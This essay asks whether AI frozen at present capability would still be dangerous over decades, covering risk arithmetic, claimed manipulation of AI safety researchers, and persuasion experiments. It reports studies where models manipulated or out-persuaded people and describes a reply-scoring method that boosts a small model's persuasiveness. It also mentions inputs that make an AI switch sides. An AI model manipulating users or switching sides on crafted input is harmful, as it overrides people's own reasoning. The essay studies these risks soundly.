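# Would AI be dangerous if it stopped improving? The case of a decades-long standstill

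## What the question holds fixed and what it leaves moving

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. Much of its literature concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The danger that gets most attention is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. The outcome researchers fear most is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Arguments about these dangers usually assume that AI will keep getting more capable.

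A capability freeze is a thought experiment in which, for the next thirty years, nobody builds an AI system more capable than today's best, while people go on using the systems they already have. It is useful even to people who don't expect a freeze, because it separates the harms that AI can do at a given level of capability from the harms that depend on its reaching a higher one. People who argue about AI often fail to distinguish the two. There is also some reason to take the scenario seriously. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, reviews the evidence and says progress could plausibly slow or level off before 2030, for example because data or energy run short. It says progress could also plausibly continue or become much faster.

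### The sceptic's challenge

A good answer to whether AI would be dangerous if it stayed as it is for thirty years has to explain who would be harmed and how. The victims might be the general public or a much smaller group, such as AI safety researchers. There might also be no victims beyond the people whom any new technology hurts through accidents, fraud and lost jobs.

A sceptic who asks this question can grant that superintelligence would be dangerous, even that it would probably kill everyone, and still call present AI harmless by comparison. People who worry about AI have already conceded much of her case. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argued that superintelligence could well destroy humanity, but that the systems of the day, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, were not a major source of existential risk because they lacked the broad understanding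 needed to carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful technologies. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, addressed to the effective altruism movement (EA) by a supporter of slowing down, goes further, arguing that if everyone stopped building superintelligent AI tomorrow, there would be no need to worry about the nightmare scenarios.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) is about present-day threats, but it also acknowledges that the most severe projected cyber risks may never arrive if progress stalls. It adds that current systems already strain existing defences, especially when programmers give them scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. The paper thus concedes to the sceptic that the worst scenarios need better AI, but not that the remaining risks are small.

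### Four things "stalled" can mean

People who say that AI has stalled may have quite different situations in mind, and her case is stronger in some than in others.

In a capability freeze, the models stop improving, but everything else can still change. Companies keep building the models into products, prices fall, and users, from hospitals to fraudsters, find new uses for them. This spread of a fixed level of capability to more users is called diffusion, and it is far from complete. Bengio and colleagues estimated that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users in early 2026. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. The models also have unused potential. When GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model, a writer in City Journal argued that even if all work on AI stopped the next day, programmers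 were nowhere close to getting everything out of the models they had. The writer called this a "capability overhang" and concluded that significant social disruption was already certain. The article opposes a pause, so the writer had a motive for saying that a pause would achieve little, but the point about unused potential doesn't depend on that motive.

A standstill could also be a technical plateau, in which progress stalls because researchers cannot find out how to build anything better. The present method, training ever larger neural networks with more data and computing power, stops producing better systems while thousands of researchers keep looking for another. Such a plateau could end in any year, and people living through it would have no way to tell when. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* notes that apparent stagnation in the field has given way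 to rapid advances before.

Governments could also impose a halt, by law or international agreement. A halt might well reach further than a freeze, because governments would have reason to restrict some existing systems. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that restraint should extend to systems that pose no immediate danger themselves, if someone could turn them into dangerous ones or use them to build dangerous ones. The main risk it discusses is models that can automate AI research. Such models could find better algorithms without any new training, so a ban that covered only the training of new models would not prevent those discoveries.

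Finally, everything around the models might stop improving too, so that chips got no cheaper and scaffolding no better. Diffusion would then be much slower, since a model too expensive for most people today would stay that way. This version is the most favourable to the sceptic and also the hardest to imagine happening. It differs from a freeze on the models alone by more than one might think, because cheaper chips could let people get better results from an unchanged model. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and one of these is to let the model use more computing power while it works on an answer.

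That leaves the boundary of a capability freeze somewhat blurred. From here on, the term means that models stop improving while use, hardware and tools continue to improve. "Stall" and "standstill" mean the same unless the context names a plateau or a halt. Better tools may bring millions of people up to what the best-equipped users can do today, but by definition they take nobody beyond that. This limit is a bit artificial, since a programmer who improves a tool can't know in advance whether the result will exceed it. Without the limit, though, the thought experiment would include the progress it is supposed to exclude.

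### A frozen technology in a moving society

Society can keep changing while AI stays the same. In a February 2024 forum post, *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, David Manheim named the mistake of assuming that if technology is held at its status quo, society will stay at its status quo too. He took the idea and the example of nuclear power from Lewis Anslow, who had criticised the habit of treating stagnation as safer than acceleration. Delaying nuclear power led to more coal, though its opponents were not campaigning for coal, because the pressure for economic growth continued and the electricity had to come from somewhere.

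Manheim applied this to AI as it stood in early 2024. He argued that disinformation made with generative AI would continue, and so would automation, because firms would deploy existing systems in new ways. He also thought that even if the world undid the last five years of AI progress, the pressure on artists, writers and middle-class jobs was very unlikely to ease, and there would be no productivity gains to pay for a universal basic income. The claim that this pressure would persist even then is the weakest. Five years before the post, no image generator could have done an illustrator's commissioned work, so it is hard to see why undoing those years would not help illustrators. The claim about deployment is much stronger, because it assumes only that firms are slow to adopt existing systems.

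One reader of the post feared that companies would use the argument to defend technologies that promise to fix problems the companies themselves caused, as fossil fuel companies do when they advertise sustainable aviation fuel and go on polluting. That reader wanted to limit the fallacy to cases like nuclear power, where a new technology would have replaced a more harmful old one. Another reader, who had worked on regulation in both industries, called nuclear power a poor comparison because campaigners had pushed that industry into heavy regulation, which was part of what made it safe. The same reader doubted that anyone could stop technical progress. Manheim answered that he was pointing to the same error of reasoning about both technologies, not comparing their safety. He added that, by the reader's own account, public pressure seemed to have stopped progress in nuclear power.

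Manheim called the matter a "risk-risk tradeoff" and left open whether to speed up, steer or shut down, without concluding that stagnation is the greater danger. He was right to be cautious, because his argument shows that the risk would change during a standstill but not whether it would rise or fall. If AI stood still for thirty years, fraudsters would get better at using the models, but banks would also get better at catching fraudsters. Courts and schools would have time to adjust to one level of AI before the next arrives, which they have never had so far. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) takes up the contrast between dynamism and stasis from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, finding it a clearer basis for criticising some AI safety proposals. A capability freeze doesn't fit neatly on either side of that contrast, because it combines stasis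 in one technology with dynamism nearly everywhere else.

### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, so it accumulates with the time spent there. The standard example is an asteroid strike. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* explains that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year for it to happen. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as building the first superintelligent system. Waiting ten years before the step does not in itself change the danger, although people may use the ten years well or badly.

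In these terms, the sceptic's position is that the catastrophic danger of AI is a step risk, and that nobody takes the step in a freeze. The Forum's entry gives her some support, describing AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk and inferring that most existential risk comes from moving to new states. It bases that inference on a rough pattern in which natural dangers tend to be state risks and man-made ones step risks. Nuclear war is a large exception. McAleese counts it among the dangers that build up year by year, although nuclear weapons are man-made, and people still live with the risk of having them around decades after their invention. Present AI might be similar, in which case the danger during a freeze would depend on how large the yearly risk is and whether it is rising or falling.

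The arithmetic is short. Let h be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, and assume that it stays constant and that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T. The chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

The figures below illustrate how the formula behaves and are not estimates of the danger from AI. In the last row, the yearly risk falls smoothly by about 13% a year, halving every five years, instead of staying constant.

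| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1%, constant | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% at first, halving every five years | 6% | 7% | 7% |

A risk that looks negligible in any given year can be serious over a long freeze. This is the best reply to someone who points out that nothing terrible has happened so far, since a few quiet years are likely even at a risk of 1% a year. The last row supports the sceptic, however. If people learn to defend themselves, nearly all the danger falls in the first decade or so. Over a century, a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks adds up to less than a constant risk of 0.1%. Diffusion could instead increase the risk, as more people get hold of the means to do harm. A yearly risk that starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years comes to about 35% over thirty years. The long-run danger therefore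 depends heavily on whether defence or diffusion is faster, and the answer may differ between a virus and a piece of malicious software.

The formula assumes that the years are independent, which is false if one harm leaves a society less able to withstand the next. Also, h can stand for any event, so a 26% chance of some disaster means little until one knows whether the disaster kills a thousand people or everyone.

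By the same calculation, a technical plateau would also be fragile. If researchers had a 5% chance each year of finding a new method that works, there would be about a 79% chance that the plateau would end within thirty years and the step risk would return.

### The date of the freeze

"AI as it is today" has meant very different things within a few years. A freeze in early 2023 would have locked in much weaker technology than one in December 2026.

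The best model of early 2023 was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. According to City Journal, it scored above the 90th percentile on many standardised tests meant for humans. It could write, summarise and answer questions, but it was poor at finishing long pieces of work unaided. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures that ability in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly software work with clear criteria for success, and METR cautions that models do worse on the messier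 work that fills most jobs.

By November 2026 the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, were doing original science. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

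McAleese's 2022 reassurance seems weaker in light of that list. One of the abilities he thought an AI would need before it became a major existential risk was to read scientific papers, plan experiments and interpret the results. Frontier models have since acquired a fair part of this ability. It doesn't follow that they are an existential risk, but anyone who wants to call the AI of 2026 harmless needs a new argument.

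The most important threshold is the point at which AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that the world should then expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if developers stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly. If AI stopped improving above that threshold, it would still speed up the development of other technology, including weapons. It is unclear whether AI in December 2026 is above it. After testing Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step beyond its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. However, a model could replace a great deal of researchers' work while falling well short of full automation.

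A one-year difference in the freeze date also matters more than it used to. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best score on the group's capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the acceleration starting around April 2024.

Findings from earlier years therefore don't all carry over equally to a freeze that begins now. Newer models can do what older ones did, so if criminals did real damage with the models of 2023, they can do it in a freeze that starts in December 2026, unless defenders have since closed the gap. But a finding that the models of 2023 were too weak to help with some crime doesn't show that later models are also too weak.

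## Manipulation of AI safety researchers with existing technology

In 2023 trevor, a writer on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, argued that these researchers were unusually likely to come under attack and that the attackers already had the technology they needed. The claim is surprising because anyone who wants to defraud or sway people with AI can find millions of easier targets. In August, trevor (2023) warned in *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits* that information warfare could "damage or even decimate the AI safety community". That autumn he explained how in a much longer post, *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*.

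### The argument from behavioural data

The attack he described doesn't require superintelligence, which he brought in mainly to explain why the researchers' work matters. His argument runs as follows:

1. Social media platforms record how millions of people behave in an environment that the platforms control, down to how fast each person scrolls past each post.
2. With that much data, a computer can find by automated trial and error which combinations of posts shift people's views or habits. Nobody has to understand why they work.
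3. Governments want this power because they see information warfare as a way to win conflicts between great powers.
4. The power grows with progress in AI, so researchers who call for a pause in AI development obstruct both the governments and the technology firms.
5. The researchers therefore become targets. They are few, they use the same phones and news feeds as everyone else, and most of them think of themselves as ordinary members of the public.

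The second step relies on the multi-armed bandit algorithm, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler has to divide his coins between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In a simple version, the program counts the trials, nᵢ, and successes, sᵢ, for each option i, such as a particular mix of posts, and estimates the option's success rate as sᵢ/nᵢ. Nine times out of ten, it shows the next user the option with the highest estimate. The tenth time, it picks one at random, in case a neglected option is better. "Success" can be anything the platform can measure, such as whether the user comes back the next day.

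Academic psychologists test a few hypotheses on small samples, whereas a platform can test thousands of variations on millions of people. In trevor's view, AI just improved this kind of search, and language models improved it further because they can read posts as well as count reactions.

His main example of what such a search might discover is the "clown attack", in which an attacker discredits an idea by making sure that the people seen voicing it have low status. Others then avoid the idea for fear of looking like them, often before they have examined it. He thought this had happened to the hypothesis that Covid leaked from a laboratory, which many people came to associate with right-wing conspiracy theorists. He was more than 70% confident that clown attacks were common and that governments, especially intelligence agencies, used them deliberately. They suit an attacker because they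 are easy to deny, since many low-status people voice ideas in public and most of them do so without anyone directing them.

When a reader asked how likely it was that someone would attack or destroy the field by 2033, trevor said about 30%. He called any figure under 20% naive, because it would require a risk below 2% a year, which he thought the FTX affair alone ruled out. (FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to effective altruist causes until the company collapsed in 2022.) He told another reader that the 30% covered heavy and repeated attacks, with damage well beyond that of the FTX crisis. His arithmetic is fine, since 2% a year comes to 18% over a decade and 30% over a decade means about 3.5% a year. But FTX failed because of fraud at a donor's company, which is poor evidence of how often states attack research communities, and it did too little damage to count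 under his own definition.

He wrote that cognitive warfare is "not a new X-risk or S-risk" (existential risk or risk of suffering on a vast scale). He cared about manipulation because the field had to survive long enough to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make very capable AI pursue the goals people intend.

### The readers' objections

One reader enjoyed the post but thought almost nothing in it was true. People have always been able to put an unwelcome idea in the mouth of a fool. The post also compared human weaknesses to "zero days", software flaws that attackers exploit before the defenders know of them. The reader said a zero day can give an attacker control of a whole computer, while its nearest human equivalent, junk food, gets people to eat perhaps 5% more. Another reader replied that even ordinary methods are strong enough to ruin lives, as religions and political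 parties show. Trevor later agreed that he should have used the term "zero day" far less, because the human weaknesses were "squishy and unreliable" by comparison.

A third reader pointed out that advertising is a good test of the claim. Companies have a strong financial incentive to influence what people buy and have had years to learn how, but targeted advertisements still reach the wrong people. YouTube hadn't even worked out that this reader was not a Christian and had never played the video game Skyrim. The reply was that people left the platforms in the mid-2010s after noticing that advertisements seemed to match their private thoughts, so software designed to keep users would have learned to make its targeting look clumsy.

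The same reader brought up social priming, the theory that subtle cues can change people's behavior without their noticing. Psychologists had reported such effects, but other teams could not reproduce them even in controlled laboratories. trevor blamed the methods of academic psychology, which he thought platforms had made obsolete. His argument also didn't depend on any one trick being reliable, because a program that can try again every day can succeed even if it often fails. He therefore considered an hour a day on social media dangerous but a single look at a screen safe.

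Others asked for evidence that anyone had used these methods against the field. One reader thought it about 70% likely that somebody had carried out a clown attack on purpose, and considered the laboratory leak a good candidate, but saw no sign that AI companies were doing this. If anything, they had done the opposite, since the heads of the major AI companies had just signed a statement that AI might be an existential risk. trevor admitted that leading safety organisations had several times done better than he expected, but answered that the world would change as much between 2023 and 2033 as it had since 2003.

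A reader commenting on a later post, *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, asked why agencies with such powers had not stopped political movements that harmed their interests, or settled whether the people of Taiwan feel Chinese. When Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter let outsiders see how the platform worked, the reader saw mostly amateurs fighting over how harshly to moderate the left and the right. The reply was that the United States, Russia and China all had the technology but probably used it mainly for defence.

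If, as these replies suggest, accurate advertisements are a sign of hidden powers and clumsy ones are a sign that the powers are well hidden, then advertisements are no evidence either way. trevor himself acknowledged that the present world would look much the same whether manipulation technology had already succeeded or had never gone beyond twentieth-century methods. He concluded that the burden of proof lay with those who think human minds are safe. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to cover a webcam, which takes almost no effort, but it can't justify a figure of 30%.

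An attacker would also face a statistical difficulty that the discussion hardly touched on, because trial and error requires large numbers of people. Telling a technique that works on 1.1% of people from one that works on 1.0%, by the usual standards of significance and power, takes about 160,000 people in each group. By trevor's count, only about 300 people worked full time on the technical problem. With 150 in each group, an attacker could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 10% against 22%. The attacker would therefore have to develop the methods on the general public and hope that they also work on researchers. The average member of the community differs a good deal from the people in the data, as trevor conceded, but he treated this as a technical problem that more computing power would solve.

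### What a freeze would do to the argument

In a capability freeze, the platforms would keep their data and collect more. Bandit algorithms would work as well as before, and governments would still want better propaganda. None of this depends on future AI. trevor believed that the main inventions dated from the late 2010s and the pandemic.

He did, however, assume in the later post that the effectiveness of psychological research and manipulation was rising tenfold every four years, which would be a factor of about 30 million over a thirty-year freeze. It is unclear what this number could measure, because a technique that works on 5% of people can't become ten times as effective twice. He thought the improvement now came mainly from AI research, with diminishing returns on everything else. A freeze would cut off that source of improvement. When a reader suggested that limited computing power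 would end the growth, he replied that the rising production of computing power could account for much of it. That part of the growth could continue in a freeze. He offered no measurements for either claim.

A freeze would also remove much of the motive. He argues that the researchers are worth attacking because a pause would deprive states and firms of the progress on which their power depends. If progress has already stopped, a campaign for a pause threatens very little. How much motive remains depends on why progress stopped. During a technical plateau, companies would still be looking for a way forward and might resent people who wanted them to give up. Under a legal halt, safety researchers would probably help check that nobody cheats, and a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to discredit them. His worry is most plausible in that situation, although he didn't discuss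 it.

The harm to everyone else would shrink too. He wanted to protect the researchers because he expected superintelligence and thought humanity would need them. If it never comes, wrecking the field would hurt its researchers and whoever benefits from their work on existing systems. If the freeze ends after thirty years, the loss could be much more serious.

### Slower damage, with no attacker

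A less dramatic account fits a standstill better. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, described six kinds of tool:

- analysers, which test and target propaganda;
- feeders, which choose what people read;
- chatbots that can argue for a given conclusion;
- coaches, which advise a person on how to persuade someone else;
- drugs that make people more suggestible;
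- "Imperius curses", inputs that make an AI system change sides.

Many of these tools already existed in some form. Kokotajlo expected both the tools and the defences against them to improve slowly, so that societies would become somewhat worse at reasoning together but would not go mad. Even that would make wars and revolutions more likely. The decline could also happen locally, inside the AI safety community or among the people it tries to influence, and he thought this would be almost as bad. Researchers could be affected just by living among ideologies that have better tools for keeping their followers, even if nobody singled them out. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment.

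In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, Barnes doubted that short encounters could change people's minds much. Being easy to manipulate was harmful in the evolutionary past, so we shouldn't expect strangers to find easy tricks that work. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. On this view, personal time limits persuasion. Friends and spouses do change people's minds, but no campaign can supply every voter with a charismatic friend. An AI company might be able to, and it could also afford to have its AI practice, since $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with human testers.

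The essay put a 30% chance on an AI companion with about as much influence on its user's opinions as a fairly charismatic partner being available at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. It gave the same chance to an assistant that people would trust over their friends on questions they couldn't check, and a 15% chance to something that would win most of a stranger's trust in a single conversation. Barnes judged the whole danger about a tenth as large as that of misaligned AI, partly because companions and assistants would take several years to spread, and more powerful AI might arrive first. In a freeze, they would have thirty years to spread without more powerful AI arriving.

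### How far AI moves people in experiments

In 2023, the readers had to argue from YouTube recommendations, but researchers have since measured AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations shifted final ratings by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

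Because the team varied one thing at a time, it could estimate what each contributed:

| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for initial training | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o (March 2025 version against August 2024) | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open-weight models | 2.32 |
| The same addition to leading commercial models | 0.63 |
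| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

Of the factors in the table, a freeze would most clearly stop growth in model size, which has a modest effect. The reply-picking method is already available. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener, used it to score at least a dozen candidate replies at every turn, and sent the best. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, of the sort that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. During a standstill, many more people could therefore acquire the persuasive power that only the leading companies have now.

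The method is also close to the automated trial and error that trevor described, scored by actual changes of opinion. It added well under one point on models that were already good. The team thought a less restricted version would do better, so the figure is probably a lower limit, but it is very far from a tenfold increase.

Personal information, which his argument depends on, mattered even less. However, the models had only a short questionnaire covering the person's opinion, the reasons for it and a few demographic details, whereas a platform has years of behavioural data. Other work suggests a larger role for personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. Because both the persuader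 and the information differed, that comparison can't show how much the information contributed.

One study has directly tested his claim about sensors. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, put 24 people in virtual reality headsets and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly had access to their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about the sensors, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Over the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% without. With so few people, the true effect on opinions could be close to zero. The chatbot with the data was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which may account for some of the difference. The study still supports his advice about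 webcams better than anything he could cite in 2023.

AI can now also beat people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The models' advantage came from how much text they produced. When the team limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. A conversation with a model raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage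 points, compared with 14 for a video.

Follow-up data suggests that an attacker would struggle to do lasting damage to a research field through AI persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants who knew more about an issue were also somewhat harder for the AI to persuade, relative to human persuaders, and safety researchers know a great deal about the issue an attacker would want to influence them on. The participants had agreed to take part for pay, and their conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. An attacker would have to get researchers to sit through similar conversations repeatedly.

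Attackers may want to make researchers act rather than change their opinions. trevor also feared that they would inflame quarrels within the community, which requires people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 people and found that a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by up to 19.7 percentage points, depending on the study. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If that carries over to AI safety researchers, pushing an existing faction into a fight would be easier than talking researchers out of their beliefs. But signing a petition is a much smaller step than breaking with colleagues, and nobody has tested whether AI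 can persuade people to do the latter.

Most of these experiments measure persuasion by argument, whereas clown attacks are supposed to work by getting around a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation in this narrower sense on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed what people believed and did. But more frequent use of the tactics was not consistently associated with more success, which counts somewhat against a theory that the tactics themselves cause the change.

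Researchers can defend themselves to some extent. Labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them does help, even though the chatbot in that study relied largely on accurate claims. A covert attacker won't give that warning, so researchers would have to provide it themselves. One of trevor's readers saw a drawback in this, because if people come to think that working on AI safety requires paranoia, that alone may put them off.

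The experiments suggest that the AI assistants researchers use at work are a greater concern than the news feeds and webcams that worried him most. It matters less that the effect fades within months if researchers talk to an assistant every day, and this daily use provides the long personal contact that Barnes thought persuasion had always lacked. Some of these assistants come from companies whose plans the researchers criticise. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. None of the experiments found a company doing this to its critics. Trying it would also be risky, because the researchers' job includes testing models for hidden behaviour.

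## The expected slowdown of 2023 to 2025 and the standing of AI safety research

A stall could also hurt AI safety researchers by making them look wrong, even without the covert manipulation that trevor feared. They experienced some of this between 2023 and 2025, when many people expected AI progress to level off. Most of the researchers kept warning about superintelligence, for reasons that had more to do with how long a stall would last than with what AI could do during one.

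### Byrnes on a plateau in language models

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote a Q&A from the point of view of an "LLM plateau-ist". A plateau-ist expects large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4 to stop improving before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world. Byrnes held this view himself, and it annoyed him that people took it as proof that AI was safe.

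He argued that language models are only one way of building AI, and that the case for worrying about AI is older than they are. If they stall, researchers will try something else. The field had looked very different ten or twenty years earlier, and he thought another ten or twenty years would be more than enough to invent a new method, refine it and scale it up. He doubted this would take much more hardware than GPT-4 had needed, because he estimated that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip. A plateau-ist could therefore be fairly sure that transformative AI would not arrive in 2023 or 2024, but should be less and less sure about later years.

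Byrnes was slightly more worried because he expected language models to fall short. He thought that dangerous AI would depend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and that this generally makes AI harder to keep safe. A reader suggested that an unknown method might just as well be easier to control. Byrnes replied that he had in mind a method closer to the way brains learn, not a completely unknown one.

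For the same reason, he thought a pause in training larger models could backfire. He expected a pause to probably help if transformative AI will be a language model, but if it will be something very different, building it requires new ideas, and researchers who can't scale up their models will spend more time looking for them. Another reader objected that better language models speed up all research, including the search for ideas. In 2023 Byrnes could answer that they were just one more productivity tool for programmers. Frontier models now do original science, so that answer is much weaker, and a plateau beginning in December 2026 would start with far better tools for ending it.

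Byrnes's case is weakest on how long a plateau would last. When a reader pointed out that many people were already looking for new algorithms, Byrnes replied that ideas don't appear as soon as people look for them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for reasoning with probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes saw no reason why someone couldn't have done so in the 1960s. But if a useful idea can go unnoticed for twenty years, so can the next breakthrough in AI, and a plateau could last for decades. Byrnes didn't claim to know how long one would last. His argument is a good reason not to count on a long plateau, but it doesn't rule one out.

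Byrnes also rejects the thought experiment instead of answering it. The sceptic asks what AI would do to people in thirty years without better models, and Byrnes replies that such a standstill probably won't happen. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to stop preparing for superintelligence, but it doesn't identify anyone whom a frozen GPT-4 would harm. He came closest to addressing the sceptic's question in a comment under the post, saying he had recently begun to wonder whether language models might be powerful enough to overthrow humanity even if better kinds of AI were possible. He still thought they weren't, but he wasn't confident enough to discourage people from preparing for that possibility.

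In June 2026 Byrnes added that he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better but aren't going to take over the world. He had meant that language models would always be bad at certain important things, however good they became at others. This version of the view is hard to test because he prefers not to say publicly what all those things are, in case he helps someone build AI that can do them.

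### The disappointment over GPT-5

The idea of a plateau reached a much larger audience in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. In a New Yorker essay, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport traced the industry's optimism to a 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers found that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. GPT-3 and GPT-4 bore this out. In late 2024, however, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. In a radio interview carried by NSPR (2025), Newport said that making models bigger had "stopped working across the board".

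The companies turned to refining models after their initial training, partly with reinforcement learning. Newport compared this to tuning a car, which can make a Camry more useful but can't turn it into a Ferrari. He thought GPT-5 was a product of this kind of refinement.

The sceptics had evidence for this view. Researchers at Apple had found that the performance of reasoning models fell to zero once puzzles became complicated enough. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had doubted since 2022 that scaling would keep working, told Newport that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024. A month before GPT-5 came out, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It concluded that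 there was plenty of time to work on the dangers of superintelligence, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

Newport wrote that if the sceptics were right, AI would advance steadily but gradually over the next few years. Programming and academia would change a great deal and a few occupations, such as voice acting, might almost disappear, but most people would use AI for chores like summarising reports. Talk of superintelligence might come to seem unserious.

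That is far from predicting a thirty-year standstill. Marcus thought that new techniques could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever humans can, as early as the 2030s. Newport wanted governments to use the "reprieve" to write good regulations. The best-known sceptics of 2025 were therefore close to Byrnes in their views on what follows a plateau.

Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* excerpts the opening of an MIT Technology Review article based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most of them said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and some were relieved, but they were as committed as ever. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner argued that if AGI were possible at any time in the next thirty years, many people should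 be working on it. Even the new forecasts were early by older standards. The Effective Altruism Forum's *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* recalls a 2016 article that took 8,500 words to justify the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

Russell was right that the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous doesn't need a date, but he was less right about the publicity. One of the most prominent warnings of 2025 was a forecast titled *AI 2027*, and people who had heard mainly about that one could understandably think the date was the main point.

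### What the models did next

Progress did not level off. Epoch AI later found that the best scores on its index had begun to rise faster around April 2024, so the reports of a slowdown came while progress was accelerating. Piper was closer to the truth than most when she wrote in Vox, soon after the Orion story, that the slowdown "matters much less than you think".

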